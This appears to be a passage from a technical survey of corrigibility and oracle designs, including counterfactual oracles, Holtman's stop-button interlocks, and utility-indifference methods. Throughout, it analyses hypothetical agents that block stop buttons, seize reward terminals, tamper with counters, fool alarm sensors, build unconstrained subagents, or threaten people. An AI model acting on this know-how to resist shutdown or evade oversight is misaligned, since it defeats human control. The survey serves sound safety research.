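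Even with a perfect predictor, we must also assume that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. Small risks can add up. If each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects accumulate, 1,000 releases add 10, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 2%. A developer would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer. If the posterior is safe, readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can rely on a simpler result, that the system becomes safe in the limit as training brings it arbitrarily close to the posterior. That result does not show whether the predictors along the way are safe.

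Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They propose training many networks from independent random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it. They also suggest checking whether gradients or other quantities that influence training can predict which networks are dangerous. Another suggested check is whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of the same claim.

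### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

Scientist AI's predictor can say what would follow from each possible forecast, but someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. The deployment code looks for a value $q$ that remains correct after publication:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q))$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)$ means that the code sets the published forecast to $q$. This stops the predictor from treating the choice of $q$ as evidence about earlier events. In the company example, the only solution is 10.5. The Covid example has no solution, so the code may publish 50%, the forecast with the smallest error. That forecast is still off by 50 percentage points, because many infections are then certain to follow.

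*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) concentrates on cases where more than one forecast would be accurate if given. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate if given, and without a forecast the probability is 0.4. A counterfactual oracle would therefore answer 0.4. Heitzig objects that this answer describes the wrong world, because the founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer.

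Bengio and colleagues let the deployment code choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. People can inspect this choice, which is openly about the founder's future, but somebody has to specify which outcomes count as harmful. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the least confident forecast, it would select 0.8 here, which is unfortunate because 0.8 is unstable. A slightly different announcement would send the startup towards 0.1 or 0.9.

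Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities. It isn't enough to require that the result of announcing a set falls inside it, because the range from 0 to 1 always passes that test. Nor can the oracle just take the smallest set that passes, because {0.1} and {0.9} both do and neither contains the other. Heitzig therefore adds a condition. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. The set must satisfy

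$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

Whichever part $C'$ of the answer readers act on, the outcome must lie in $C$. Every value in $C$ must also be the outcome of readers acting on some part of the answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

A computer can build the set by starting with an empty one and adding values. With no answer, the probability of success is 0.4, so the computer adds 0.4. Announcing 0.4 changes the probability to 0.31, so it adds that too. Announcing 0.31, or both values together, leads to further values, and the process continues down towards 0.1. In Heitzig's calculation, the resulting set contains the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. The set never reaches 0.8 or 0.9 because the process starts below the unstable forecast. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version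 that must include every self-fulfilling forecast, which gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Suppose the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast and never falls when the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. The interval then runs from the outcome without a forecast, which is what the counterfactual oracle reports, to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5 if lenders react to the midpoint. The startup doesn't meet the condition on ranges, because a vague answer unsettles the founder.

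Because the rule is fixed in advance, the oracle has nothing to choose. But readers still have to decide how to act, and a wide interval gives them little guidance. In the Covid example, the interval covers everything from 0 to 1. Heitzig's method also requires estimates of how people would react to sets that the oracle never announces, which worsens the problem of missing labels.

### Making two predictors compete

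Hudson has proposed scoring predictors against each other in a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose two predictors forecast the company's profit as $x_1$ and $x_2$, Alice publishes the average, and the expected profit is then $\bar y$. If each predictor's score is its rival's squared error minus its own, the first expects

$$(x_2 - \bar y)^2 - (x_1 - \bar y)^2$$

The variance of the profit raises both errors equally, so it cancels out. Neither predictor gains by making the profit easier to predict.

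In the earlier example with speculators, a single oracle did best by publishing 8.4, which led to an average profit of 9.24. If two competing predictors both say 8.4, either can gain by moving to 10.5. When one does, the published average rises to 9.45 and the expected profit to 9.87, so the predictor that moved wins by about 1.76. Once both say 10.5, neither can gain by changing its forecast.

Competition also helps the manager choosing between projects with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. A single oracle could reduce its expected penalty by giving the first project a 20% chance, so that the manager picks the second. If one of two predictors does this and the other is honest, a manager who averages their forecasts still picks the first project, and the dishonest predictor's expected penalty is 0.09 higher than its rival's.

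This works only under certain conditions:

- The predictors need the same information. If one already knows how the second project will turn out, it beats its rival by about 0.19 on average whenever the manager picks that project, so it has a reason to talk down the other one.
- A single dissenting forecast must be able to change the decision. If the manager used the lower forecast for each project and both predictors put the first at 20%, neither would gain by telling the truth.
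- Each predictor must care only about its score on the current question. Otherwise the two could take turns losing, in exchange for easier questions later.

Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling when predictors compete. Suppose the founder and her investors act on the average of two forecasts. If both predictors forecast 0.9, either can win by switching to 0.1, because the average falls to 0.5 and the startup's chance of success drops to about 0.42, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. A forecast of 0.1 also beats a rival's forecast of 0.8. Both predictors therefore end up at 0.1, and the startup probably fails because its founder chose to average the forecasts.

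### Whether the guarantee survives in a useful system

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that a predictor on its own would be useful enough to compete with AI agents. Scientists learn about causes by intervening, and records of what happened often fit several causal explanations. A system that can't experiment might not be able to tell which one is right. One reply is that the records include other people's experiments, and that simple assumptions, such as causes preceding their effects, rule out many explanations. Bengio and colleagues add that people or separate code can run searches and experiments and give the predictor the results as new information, as long as training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

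That reply moves the agency into the surrounding system, which the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who asks how to cure cancer may get a plan that involves building a powerful agent. Or the deployment code may use an ordinary AI agent to propose actions and the predictor to check them. Suppose the check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 different harmful plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The predictor doesn't need to be deceptive for this to happen, because the agent's search finds its errors.

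Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes and deliberate misuse from their guarantee, and leave safety arguments for agents built on the predictor to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the argument as formal but dependent on assumptions, and describes agentic extensions as current research. A developer can set stricter thresholds and limit the number of attempts, but the strength of these ordinary safeguards depends on the agent. So for now the critics are right that the guarantee does not extend to an agent. The predictor may still be a better guardrail than a model trained to please its users, and tests could show whether it is.

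Another doubt is that the network might contain a learned optimiser with hidden goals, which could give sensible explanations while understating certain risks. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, that it has to evaluate explicit statements when it explains an answer, and that sustained deception would raise its loss. They acknowledge that the network may contain knowledge it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

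### What each design requires and answers

| Design | What the trainer has to do | Company's profit | Startup's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | hide a random share of answers and wait for the results | 6 | 0.4 |
| Scientist AI | attribute claims to sources, keep the effects of answers out of training, teach the predictor to evaluate unpublished forecasts | 10.5 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, chosen by an audited rule |
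| Set-valued oracle | train a predictor of reactions to whole sets | 6 to 10.5 | 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered values up to 0.40, or 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Competing predictors | train two equally informed predictors and score the difference | 10.5 | depends on how readers combine the forecasts |

A self-fulfilling forecast can be the wrong thing to ask for when the purpose is to warn people. In the earlier flood example, suppose officials evacuate the valley whenever the forecast exceeds 50 deaths. Any forecast above 50 then leads to no deaths, and any other forecast leads to 300, so no forecast comes true. The counterfactual oracle still gives 300. Scientist AI's predictor could give the same figure if officials asked what would happen without a published forecast, and it could also predict how many people would die after a warning. The counterfactual oracle's trainers can check its figure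 against real cases in which nobody saw the forecast. Scientist AI's trainers have to trust that what the predictor learned from other records applies to this valley.

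## Making an agent plan in an altered world model

An oracle affects events only through its answers, whereas an agent can act on the world directly. For example, a factory robot that expects to lose reward when someone presses its stop button can park a pallet in front of the button. Holtman removes the incentive to block the button by having the robot plan in an altered world model, in which pressing the button doesn't stop it. The robot then performs the planned action in the real world, where the button works.

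### From the learning world to the planning world

The design procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the learning world as a causal diagram, including the record of observations from which the agent learns.
2. Project it into a planning world built from the learned predictor $L$ and a reward function $R$, with the agent's actions as decisions.
3. Find every path of arrows that runs from a decision through the protected variable to a reward, and break it by deleting or re-routing arrows.
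4. Define the agent so that at every time step it finds the best policy in the altered planning world and performs the resulting action in the real one.

The third step leaves the designer some choice. In the bakery example, the designer cut the arrow from today's batch to tomorrow's custom. The designer could instead let customers react as they really would, but calculate each day's profit from the first day's custom. Later decisions must then ignore later custom too, or it could still affect profit by changing the batch size. Either way, a program that starts on a busy day plans to bake small batches and earn 30.

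Holtman defines indifference by asking what happens when someone overrides a variable. Let $\mathcal{U}_p$ be the expected total reward of the best policy in planning world $p$, and let $q_D$ be a copy of $p$ in which the variable $X$ follows some other rule $D$. The agent is indifferent to $X$ if

$$\mathcal{U}_p = \mathcal{U}_{q_D} \quad \text{for every rule } D$$

A designer can check for indifference to $X$ from the diagram alone. The agent is indifferent to $X$ if at least one path leads from a decision to $X$, but no path runs from a decision through $X$ to a reward. If a path led from $X$ to a reward, joining it to the path from the decision to $X$ would create a path that the second condition rules out. So $X$ cannot affect the reward.

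The two bakery edits show why the condition mentions a path from a decision to $X$. With the re-routed arrows, the planned profit stays at 30 even if the designer makes the shop quiet on days two and three, so the program is indifferent to custom on those days. With the cut arrow, the same change lowers the planned profit from 30 to 18, so the program prefers a busy shop, but its decisions can't make the shop busier in its planning world. Both edits remove the incentive to control custom, but only re-routing produces indifference in Holtman's sense.

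Deleting all of an agent's rewards would make it indifferent to anything, but it would then have no reason to do anything useful. The difficulty is finding an edit that removes one incentive and still leads to sensible actions in the real world.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

Holtman's simplest design changes only the length of the planning world. The agent may run forever, but it plans only $N$ steps ahead each time.

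With $N = 1$, the bakery program always bakes small batches. With $N = 2$, on a busy day it bakes a large batch so that the shop will still be busy the next day, when it plans to bake a small one. But the next morning it again plans two days ahead and makes the same choice, so it never bakes the small batch and behaves just like a program that plans years ahead.

An agent with a short horizon can therefore still follow a consistent course for a long time, but it won't make investments that pay off late. Suppose a new oven costs 30 and adds 5 to each day's profit. A program that plans ten days ahead would buy it, and one that plans five days ahead would not. Holtman sees this as a safety feature because the agent won't build up new capabilities over a long period, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future also have no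 immediate effect. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The agent can still do harm within $N$ steps, and it ignores any harm that comes later. If a leaking tank will poison a river in twenty days, a penalty for poisoning the river has no effect on an agent that plans ten days ahead.

Holtman also presented the designs from *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. One reader objected that human plans, and probably those of future AI systems, have no fixed time steps. "Go to the shop" is a single item in a plan but covers a large and unpredictable number of movements, so it is unclear what planning $N$ steps ahead means for such a planner.

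Holtman replied that a designer can choose a very short basic step, such as a millisecond, and treat each larger item as an approximation. For each item, the learning system must estimate the state it leads to, the reward it collects and how long it takes. The planner adds up the durations and stops when the time runs out. Suppose the horizon is ten days and a plan has two items. The first takes six days, and the second takes three or six days with equal probability and earns 20 on completion. The plan finishes in time in only half the cases, so the planner counts an expected reward of 10 for the second item.

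The method depends on the estimates of duration. If the learning system wrongly predicts that the second item will always take three days, the planner counts the full 20, half of which lies beyond its horizon. Holtman conceded that the design would not work with a system that couldn't estimate durations at all, but he thought they would be fairly easy to learn from time-stamped records. This seems right for routine tasks but less convincing for new projects, whose duration people often underestimate.

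### A stop button that has no effect in the plan

Holtman's second design has three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. The agent has an operating mode $m$, which is "go" at first and switches permanently to "stop" if any of the following happens:

- someone presses the stop button
- the agent has run for more than $T_{max}$ steps
- the expected total reward in the planning world, $\mathcal{U}_p$, exceeds a limit $U_{max}$

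The agent's policy is

$$\pi(o,s,m) = \begin{cases} \pi_p^*(s) & \text{if } m = \text{go} \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m = \text{stop} \end{cases}$$

The mode exists only in the learning world. In the planning world, someone may press the button, and the predictor may correctly forecast this, but the agent can keep acting afterwards.

Suppose a robot makes 10 paperclips an hour during an eight-hour shift. There is a 50% chance that someone will press its button after three hours, and the robot could prevent this by spending the first hour blocking the button.

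| Plan | Expected paperclips if the button works in the planning world | Expected paperclips if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 55 | 80 |
| block the button first | 70 | 70 |

An ordinary planner would block the button, but Holtman's agent leaves it alone because blocking it takes an hour and brings no benefit in the planning world. If someone presses the button, the agent stops with 30 paperclips, 50 fewer than it planned. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a related method for agents whose goals people may want to update. The method elicits predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

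The time limit protects people if something prevents the overseers from pressing the button. The limit on expected reward is meant for an agent that becomes much more capable before anyone can react. Holtman follows Bertrand Russell in treating the ability to achieve goals as power, whether it comes from intelligence, money or anything else, and measures this power with $\mathcal{U}_p$. If the robot normally expects to make 80 paperclips and then finds a plan to make a million, the interlock stops it before it acts on the plan.

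This measure only detects power that the agent can turn into reward. It also depends on the size of the rewards. Holtman recommends capping the reward at each step, say at 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total then can't exceed 5,000/(1 − 0.99) = 500,000. If a designer overlooks this limit and sets $U_{max}$ above it, the interlock will never stop the agent, however powerful it becomes.

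### An oracle with a blank screen

Holtman also applies the method to oracles. His oracle is an agent whose only action is to display a text on a screen. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever answer the oracle picks. If $F$ is the quantity the question asks about, the oracle chooses the answer

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[\,\mathrm{qual}(a, F) \mid \text{blank screen}\,]$$

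where $\mathrm{qual}$ measures how well the answer predicts $F$. The answer affects the score but has no effect on people in the planning world, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing them. For the company with an underlying strength of 6, it should forecast 6, as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does. Armstrong's version has to hide some of its answers, whereas people can read all of Holtman's.

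This leaves the learning system without the data it needs. The predictor must predict what happens after a blank screen, but if people read every answer, the record contains no blank screens. Suppose the learning system has learned from the record that the company's profit is $4.2 + 0.6x$ when the forecast is $x$. If it treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it will predict a profit of 4.2. That would be correct if lenders read a forecast of zero, but when they read nothing, the profit is 6.

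One way to get the data is to bring back occasional random erasures in the real world. Holtman describes these as a special kind of exploration, because the agent takes an unusual action to find out what follows. The oracle then loses its advantage over Armstrong's design, although it might need fewer erasures if the learning system generalises well from them.

Holtman also suggests using past occasions when people asked about something else. If last year's question was about floods, the answer probably revealed nothing about the company's profit, so that year's records can show what the company earns when nobody has read a forecast of its profit.

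This requires no erasures, but the two situations can differ in ways that matter. For example, people might ask about the company only when they have heard bad news. If it earned 8 on average in years without a question, an oracle that relied on those years would overestimate its earnings unless it also knew about the bad news. Random erasures avoid this problem because chance decides which questions go unanswered. As with Armstrong's design, though, the answers become harder to interpret if people who get a blank screen turn to a second oracle.

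### Editing a model that nobody can read

A reader of Holtman's forum posts doubted that anyone could edit the world model of an advanced AI system, because the model would be learned and would keep changing. The designer would have to find every part that represents "I get turned off", and the system might represent that idea in four unconnected ways. After the designer deleted them all, the system might work out the idea again.

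Holtman replied that his designs don't require this. The designer builds the frame of the planning world by hand and inserts the learned predictor, which can be an unreadable neural network. The predictor supplies the next state for a given state and action. The frame determines which actions the planner may consider, and it has no rule that forces the agent to do nothing after someone presses the button.

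The reader also asked how this differed from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman answered that a curious agent would eventually discover a secret switch, and the designer would then have to worry about how it would react. His agent can know all about the button and still have no interest in it.

The reply is convincing for the three designs above. They change the number of planning steps, the rule that turns a mode into an action, and the text that reaches the screen, which are all parts of the frame. But many unwanted influences lie outside it. Suppose the bakery program's predictor represents the shop as a list of 10,000 numbers that nobody can interpret. Its designer can't cut the arrow from today's batch to tomorrow's customers, because the model has no separate arrow for that influence. A recommender system that changes its users' opinions poses the same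 problem. In these cases the reader's objection stands, unless the designer can train a model with a separate, identifiable component for the protected variable.

Even in the stop button example, the learned predictor can bring the button's effect on the real robot back into the planning world, which is meant to leave it out. The predictor should forecast the effects of whatever action the planner proposes, but it might instead forecast the effects of what the real robot would do. If it always did this, every plan would look equally good and the robot would freeze. Holtman also considered a predictor that does this half the time. After someone presses the button, a planned action would then have only a 50% chance of working in the planning world. In the paperclip example, leaving the button alone would be worth 67.5 instead of 80, while blocking it would still be worth 70, so the robot would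 block it.

A learned predictor might rely on the action that the robot's program usually chooses, instead of the action the robot actually takes. Holtman thinks a good learning system is very unlikely to make this mistake. A test can reveal it by putting the robot in some state and making it take an action that its program would never choose. A predictor that makes the mistake will probably forecast the wrong result.

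The stop button creates a learning problem much like that of the blank screen. The real robot does nothing after its button is pressed, so the record contains no case in which it kept working. "Doing nothing produces no paperclips" and "a pressed button means no paperclips" both fit the data. If the predictor learned the second rule, the robot would have a reason to keep its button from being pressed. To prevent this, engineers could disconnect the interlock in a supervised test and let the robot work with the button pressed. They should also record the action the robot actually took. If the record lists the planned action "make paperclips" beside an output of zero, the predictor will learn the wrong rule.

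If people could read the world model, they could make many more changes to it. Holtman imagines one that consists of a list of physical objects. A designer could add an imaginary barrier around the robot's computer instead of paying to build a real one. The designer could also give people in the planning world powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose any fight and doesn't start one. Deleting weapons that people really have would leave the agent unprepared for them. Holtman warns that making people stronger in the planning world could backfire if they can change the agent's goals.

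### Reasons to block the button anyway

The altered planning world removes only the agent's direct incentive to keep people from pressing the stop button, which is that being stopped reduces its reward. The agent may still have indirect reasons to do so. In Holtman's example, an agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The predictor forecasts that people are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button, so the best plan may begin by blocking access to it.

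The limit on expected reward may not prevent this. Suppose honest work produces 80 paperclips. A threat produces 500 if the robot reaches the button before anyone else, but only 20 if people get there first and refuse to help. If the robot has probability $p$ of getting there first, the threat produces an expected $20 + 480p$ paperclips, which is more than 80 when $p$ exceeds 12.5%. With $U_{max}$ at 200, the interlock stops the robot only if $p$ exceeds 37.5%. Between these two values, the robot carries out the threat. Lowering $U_{max}$ to 100 narrows this range to between 12.5% and about 17%, but the interlock will then also stop the robot if its honest output rises by more than a quarter.

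Holtman's remedy is good oversight. If the predictor forecasts that people would always reach the button before the agent could block it, a plan that depends on blocking it is no longer attractive. The overseers must therefore actually be that fast, and the learning system must predict that they are.

The planning world can also create conflicts that wouldn't arise in reality. People there press the button and see the robot keep working, so they may try to cut its power cable. A planner that foresees this has a reason to guard the cable, even though in reality the button would have stopped the robot and nobody would have touched it. Holtman mentions simulations of a related agent in which the people in the planning world attack the agent because their controls don't work.

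Errors in the learned model can give the agent further reasons to prevent the button from being pressed. In Holtman's example, the predictor wrongly forecasts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory, so the agent would prevent this to save the factory. Holtman considers such a large error unlikely, and recommends starting the agent only once its predictor is fairly accurate.

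Random exploration can do damage that the agent never planned. Suppose the robot acts once a second, 1% of its actions are random, and one random action in 10,000 would break the interlock. The robot would then break the interlock about once every twelve days. A designer can forbid random actions near safety equipment, but this works only if the robot can determine its location.

The agent may also build a second agent, or subagent, to help with its task. It would design the subagent to earn reward in the planning world, where interlocks add nothing to reward, so the subagent would probably have none. The limit on expected reward covers the two together and may stop the main agent before it finishes building the subagent. But if they cross the limit after the subagent has started, the interlock stops only the main agent. The stop button also stops only the main agent. Holtman calls the general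 problem of stopping subagents unsolved.

### Whether a more intelligent agent would remove its interlocks

A common argument is that none of these designs can last, because the agent's goal is to maximise $R$ and the interlocks hinder that goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will remove them.

Holtman answers that this argument confuses two agents. The agent in the planning world maximises $R$, and it has no interlocks to remove. The agent in the learning world has interlocks, but it doesn't maximise $R$. It performs whatever action the planning calculation produces. Anyone who insists on describing the real agent as a maximiser can give it the reward

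$$R^{\pi} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it takes the action prescribed by } \pi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Judged by this reward, the agent behaves perfectly rationally when it lets someone stop it.

The reward $R^{\pi}$ adds little to the case for safety, because one can write such a reward for any policy, including one that tears out the stop button. Holtman notes that it can make any behaviour count as rational. The distinction between the two agents is more useful, because greater intelligence makes the agent's predictor more accurate and improves its search for plans, but neither change adds the missing interlock to the planning world. In the paperclip example, a perfect planner still values leaving the button alone at 80 and blocking it at 70.

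One critic in a forum discussion compared such designs to an AI system that believes 2 + 2 = 5. The critic said people would have to train the system while it was still weak enough to be safe and then make it much more capable, and suspected that at some point it would start to act as if 2 + 2 = 4. Holtman replied that his agent's false model is far more limited because it concerns only the inside of the agent's own computer. He also pointed out that almost no existing AI system resisted being switched off.

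We can learn little about much more capable systems from current ones. But the rest of Holtman's reply holds if engineers write the planner's frame by hand and the learning system can't change it, though not if the agent learns how to plan from rewards for real-world results. Such an agent loses reward whenever someone stops it, so training would favour plans that take the button into account.

The hand-written frame also has to stay intact. The agent's computer is a physical object, and an accurate predictor may include it in the planning world. Suppose the reward is the number that a paperclip counter sends to the computer. The agent could raise the reward by making more paperclips, tampering with the counter, or altering the computer so that a huge number appears in its input. Altering the computer could accidentally destroy the interlock software. A more intelligent agent may therefore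 remove its interlocks, though for a different reason from the one in the common argument.

Holtman proposes several defences against tampering. The cap on the reward at each step limits the total reward the agent can earn by tampering to some maximum $B$. The designer can then put alarm sensors around the counter and the computer, and subtract $200B$ from the reward whenever the sensors detect an intruder. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of getting past the sensors, the expected penalty is $2B$, which is more than it could gain.

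An agent might still find a reliable way to fool the sensors, so Holtman suggests adding a decoy, a button that earns the agent more than $B$ but is protected by its own alarms. The penalty for setting off these alarms is larger than the reward for the button but smaller than the penalty for approaching the computer. An agent that has learned to fool the alarms should therefore go to the decoy first. Pressing the button stops the agent in the real world, but this interlock too is missing from the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand. All of this depends on the predictor being accurate about the sensors, and Holtman accepts that no combination of defences eliminates the risk.

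An agent that is merely indifferent to being stopped has no reason to keep its off switch working, and might dismantle it for spare parts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead makes access to the off switch one of the agent's goals. The design has five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people and access to the off switch ahead of the task, so the agent would not block the switch for any gain on the task.

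Holtman's agent also does not prepare to be stopped. A crane that plans as if it will keep moving may swing a load over a walkway, even if it predicts that someone will press the button while the load is there. Holtman suggests that a stopped agent could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead of doing nothing, but the procedure has to work from whatever position the planner has left the crane in. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stronger property called shutdown instructability. It is a form of corrigibility, which they describe as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that this property implies appropriate behaviour during shutdown and avoids harm to the user, neither of which follows from indifference to the button.

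## Letting people change an agent's goal without giving it a reason to interfere

A stop button is enough when people only need the agent to stop. More often they will find a mistake in its reward function and need to replace it while the agent keeps working. Holtman imagines owners who want an agent to make people happy. They can't define happiness, so they begin by rewarding the agent for every smiling person. When the agent uses drugs to make people smile, they enter a new function that counts only people who aren't on such drugs. They do this at an input terminal, which sends the latest reward function to the agent's computer. The agent can reach the terminal too, and it may score higher by entering a function of its own.

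### Ten paperclips or a huge number

In Holtman's example, the reward function initially counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the step to enter a reward function that gives $10^{10000}$ per step whatever happens.

An ordinary planner scores each future step with the function it expects the terminal to hold at that step. Suppose it looks two steps ahead and could make 10 more paperclips in the second. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the two plans are worth

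$$\text{make paperclips: } 10 + 10\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{seize the terminal: } 0 + 10^{10000}\,\gamma$$

The planner therefore seizes the terminal. It would try even if the people guarding the terminal had a 99% chance of stopping it, because 1% of $10^{10000}$ is still $10^{9998}$.

Holtman's safer agent has a planning world with two changes. Every future reward comes from the function that the terminal holds now, and the planned actions cannot depend on later signals from the terminal. The sums become

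$$\text{make paperclips: } 10 + 10\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{seize the terminal: } 0 + 10\gamma$$

This agent makes paperclips, even if its predictor correctly forecasts that it could put the huge function into the terminal.

In the real world the terminal still works. The agent reads it at every step and builds a new planning world around whatever function it finds there. If people replace the paperclip function with one for staples, the agent plans to make staples from then on. People can also prepare a function that rewards only shutting down, so they can use the terminal as a stop button.

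### Compensating the agent for the change

Holtman's two edits reproduce the effect of an older family of methods, which change the reward and leave the planning world alone. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it turns hostile. The system then has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the explosion. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies the same conflict in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent's current values give it a motive to manipulate how people choose its future values, and making the agent indifferent avoids this.

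The note *Indifference utility functions* gives the compensating term for a button that switches an agent from utility $u$ to utility $v$. Let $I$ be 1 if someone presses the button and the switch works, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises

$$(1 - I)\,u + I\,(v + C)$$

$$C = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{pressed, switch fails}] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{pressed, switch works}]$$

The designer lets the switch fail with some small probability, so that the first expectation refers to an event that can happen. Erasure events give an oracle the same kind of rare comparison case.

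The robot in the earlier stop-button example makes 10 paperclips an hour for eight hours and can spend the first hour blocking its button. This time, people are certain to press the button after three hours, which switches the robot to staples. The robot can make 20 staples in the remaining five hours, and $v$ counts only staples. Without compensation, the robot expects 20 if it leaves the button alone and 70 if it blocks it, so it chooses to block it. The compensation is $C = 80 - 20 = 60$, which raises the value of leaving the button alone to 20 + 60 = 80. This is more than the 70 from blocking the button, so the robot has no reason to block it.

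The same term also stops the robot from hurrying people towards an attractive new goal. If each staple were worth 100, $v$ would be 2,000 and $C$ would be −1,920, and the total would again be 80.

The amount has to be right. If the robot received only 40 when the button was pressed, it would block the button, because an unpressed button would be worth 60. If it received 80, it would gain by getting people to press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses an extreme case, agents whose goal is to be shut down. Soares and his co-authors had objected that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

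Designers could instead try to change the agent's beliefs, so that it treats a press as impossible. In an early post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong worried that a very intelligent system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and act to restore them. He also suggested passing an oracle's answers through a process with a tiny chance of erasing them, which anticipates the counterfactual oracle.

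Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that designers can use an agent's reward to make it act as if it held a false belief. If the agent receives the same fixed reward whenever some event happens, and it can't influence the probability of that event, it behaves exactly as if the event were impossible.

The running example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it decides who gets a wristband, which is meant to show that the wearer is old enough to drink. At the bar, it sells drinks to people with wristbands. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot judges age correctly by appearance two-thirds of the time. A person checks 1% of visitors afterwards, and the robot loses 1 point for each mistake the check finds. It earns 1 point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband.

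The robot gives everybody a wristband because it expects 0.99 points per visitor that way, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar. The correction cancels the points the robot expects to earn at the bar, so at the door the robot compares only the penalties, which average 1/300 of a point for judging by appearance and 1/200 for giving everybody a wristband. It now judges by appearance, and at the bar it still sells drinks to anyone with a wristband.

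Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that this correction is unstable, because an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward. That is reasonable when the designer has chosen the new function in advance, but it would be disastrous at Holtman's terminal, where the agent could enter a function worth $10^{10000}$ and gain enormously by keeping even 1% of that value.

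### What Soares and others found missing

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion of corrigibility and examined utility functions meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* breaks the problem of switching goals into three requirements:

- The agent should not try to prevent people from using the switch.
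- It should not try to cause them to use it.
- It should keep the switch and its effect in place, even if it can modify itself.

Compensation addresses the first two but not the third, because an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain this switch, just as it has no reason to maintain a stop button. Soares and his co-authors also required an agent to pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it creates. They concluded that no existing proposal met all their requirements and that even this simple problem remained unsolved.

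Designers can also miscalculate the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that pays an agent what it would expect to earn from the point where it reaches the button. This can give the agent a reason to take a route that never reaches the button, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests paying what the agent would have earned by avoiding shutdown altogether.

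Another difficulty is the minus sign in front of $v$. According to *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong page with the same title as Armstrong's paper, an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein convinced people that one version with such an offset is flawed. In the paperclip example, the robot could gain by making the new goal look harder than it is. If it got the calculation to predict only 5 staples and then made 20, its compensation would be 75 and its total 95.

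Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, built a terminal agent with a compensating term of this kind. When the function in the terminal changes from $p$ to $i$, the agent receives an extra

$$V^*_{p} - V^*_{i}$$

where $V^*_{p}$ is the most it could expect to earn from its current situation if $p$ stayed in force forever, and $V^*_{i}$ is the same for $i$. Holtman proved that this agent always takes the action that would be best if the current function never changed. The 2021 agent, with its edited planning world, behaves in exactly the same way. Its advantage is that a designer can see from the diagram which influences are missing, whereas the 2020 version needed long proofs.

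### Optimising with the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the same principle back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state. At time $k$, a standard agent and one that optimises with its current reward function maximise different sums:

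$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The second sum does not specify what the agent assumes about its own future actions. If people change the function tomorrow, tomorrow's actions will serve the new function. One variant accounts for this when it plans today, and the other ignores it.

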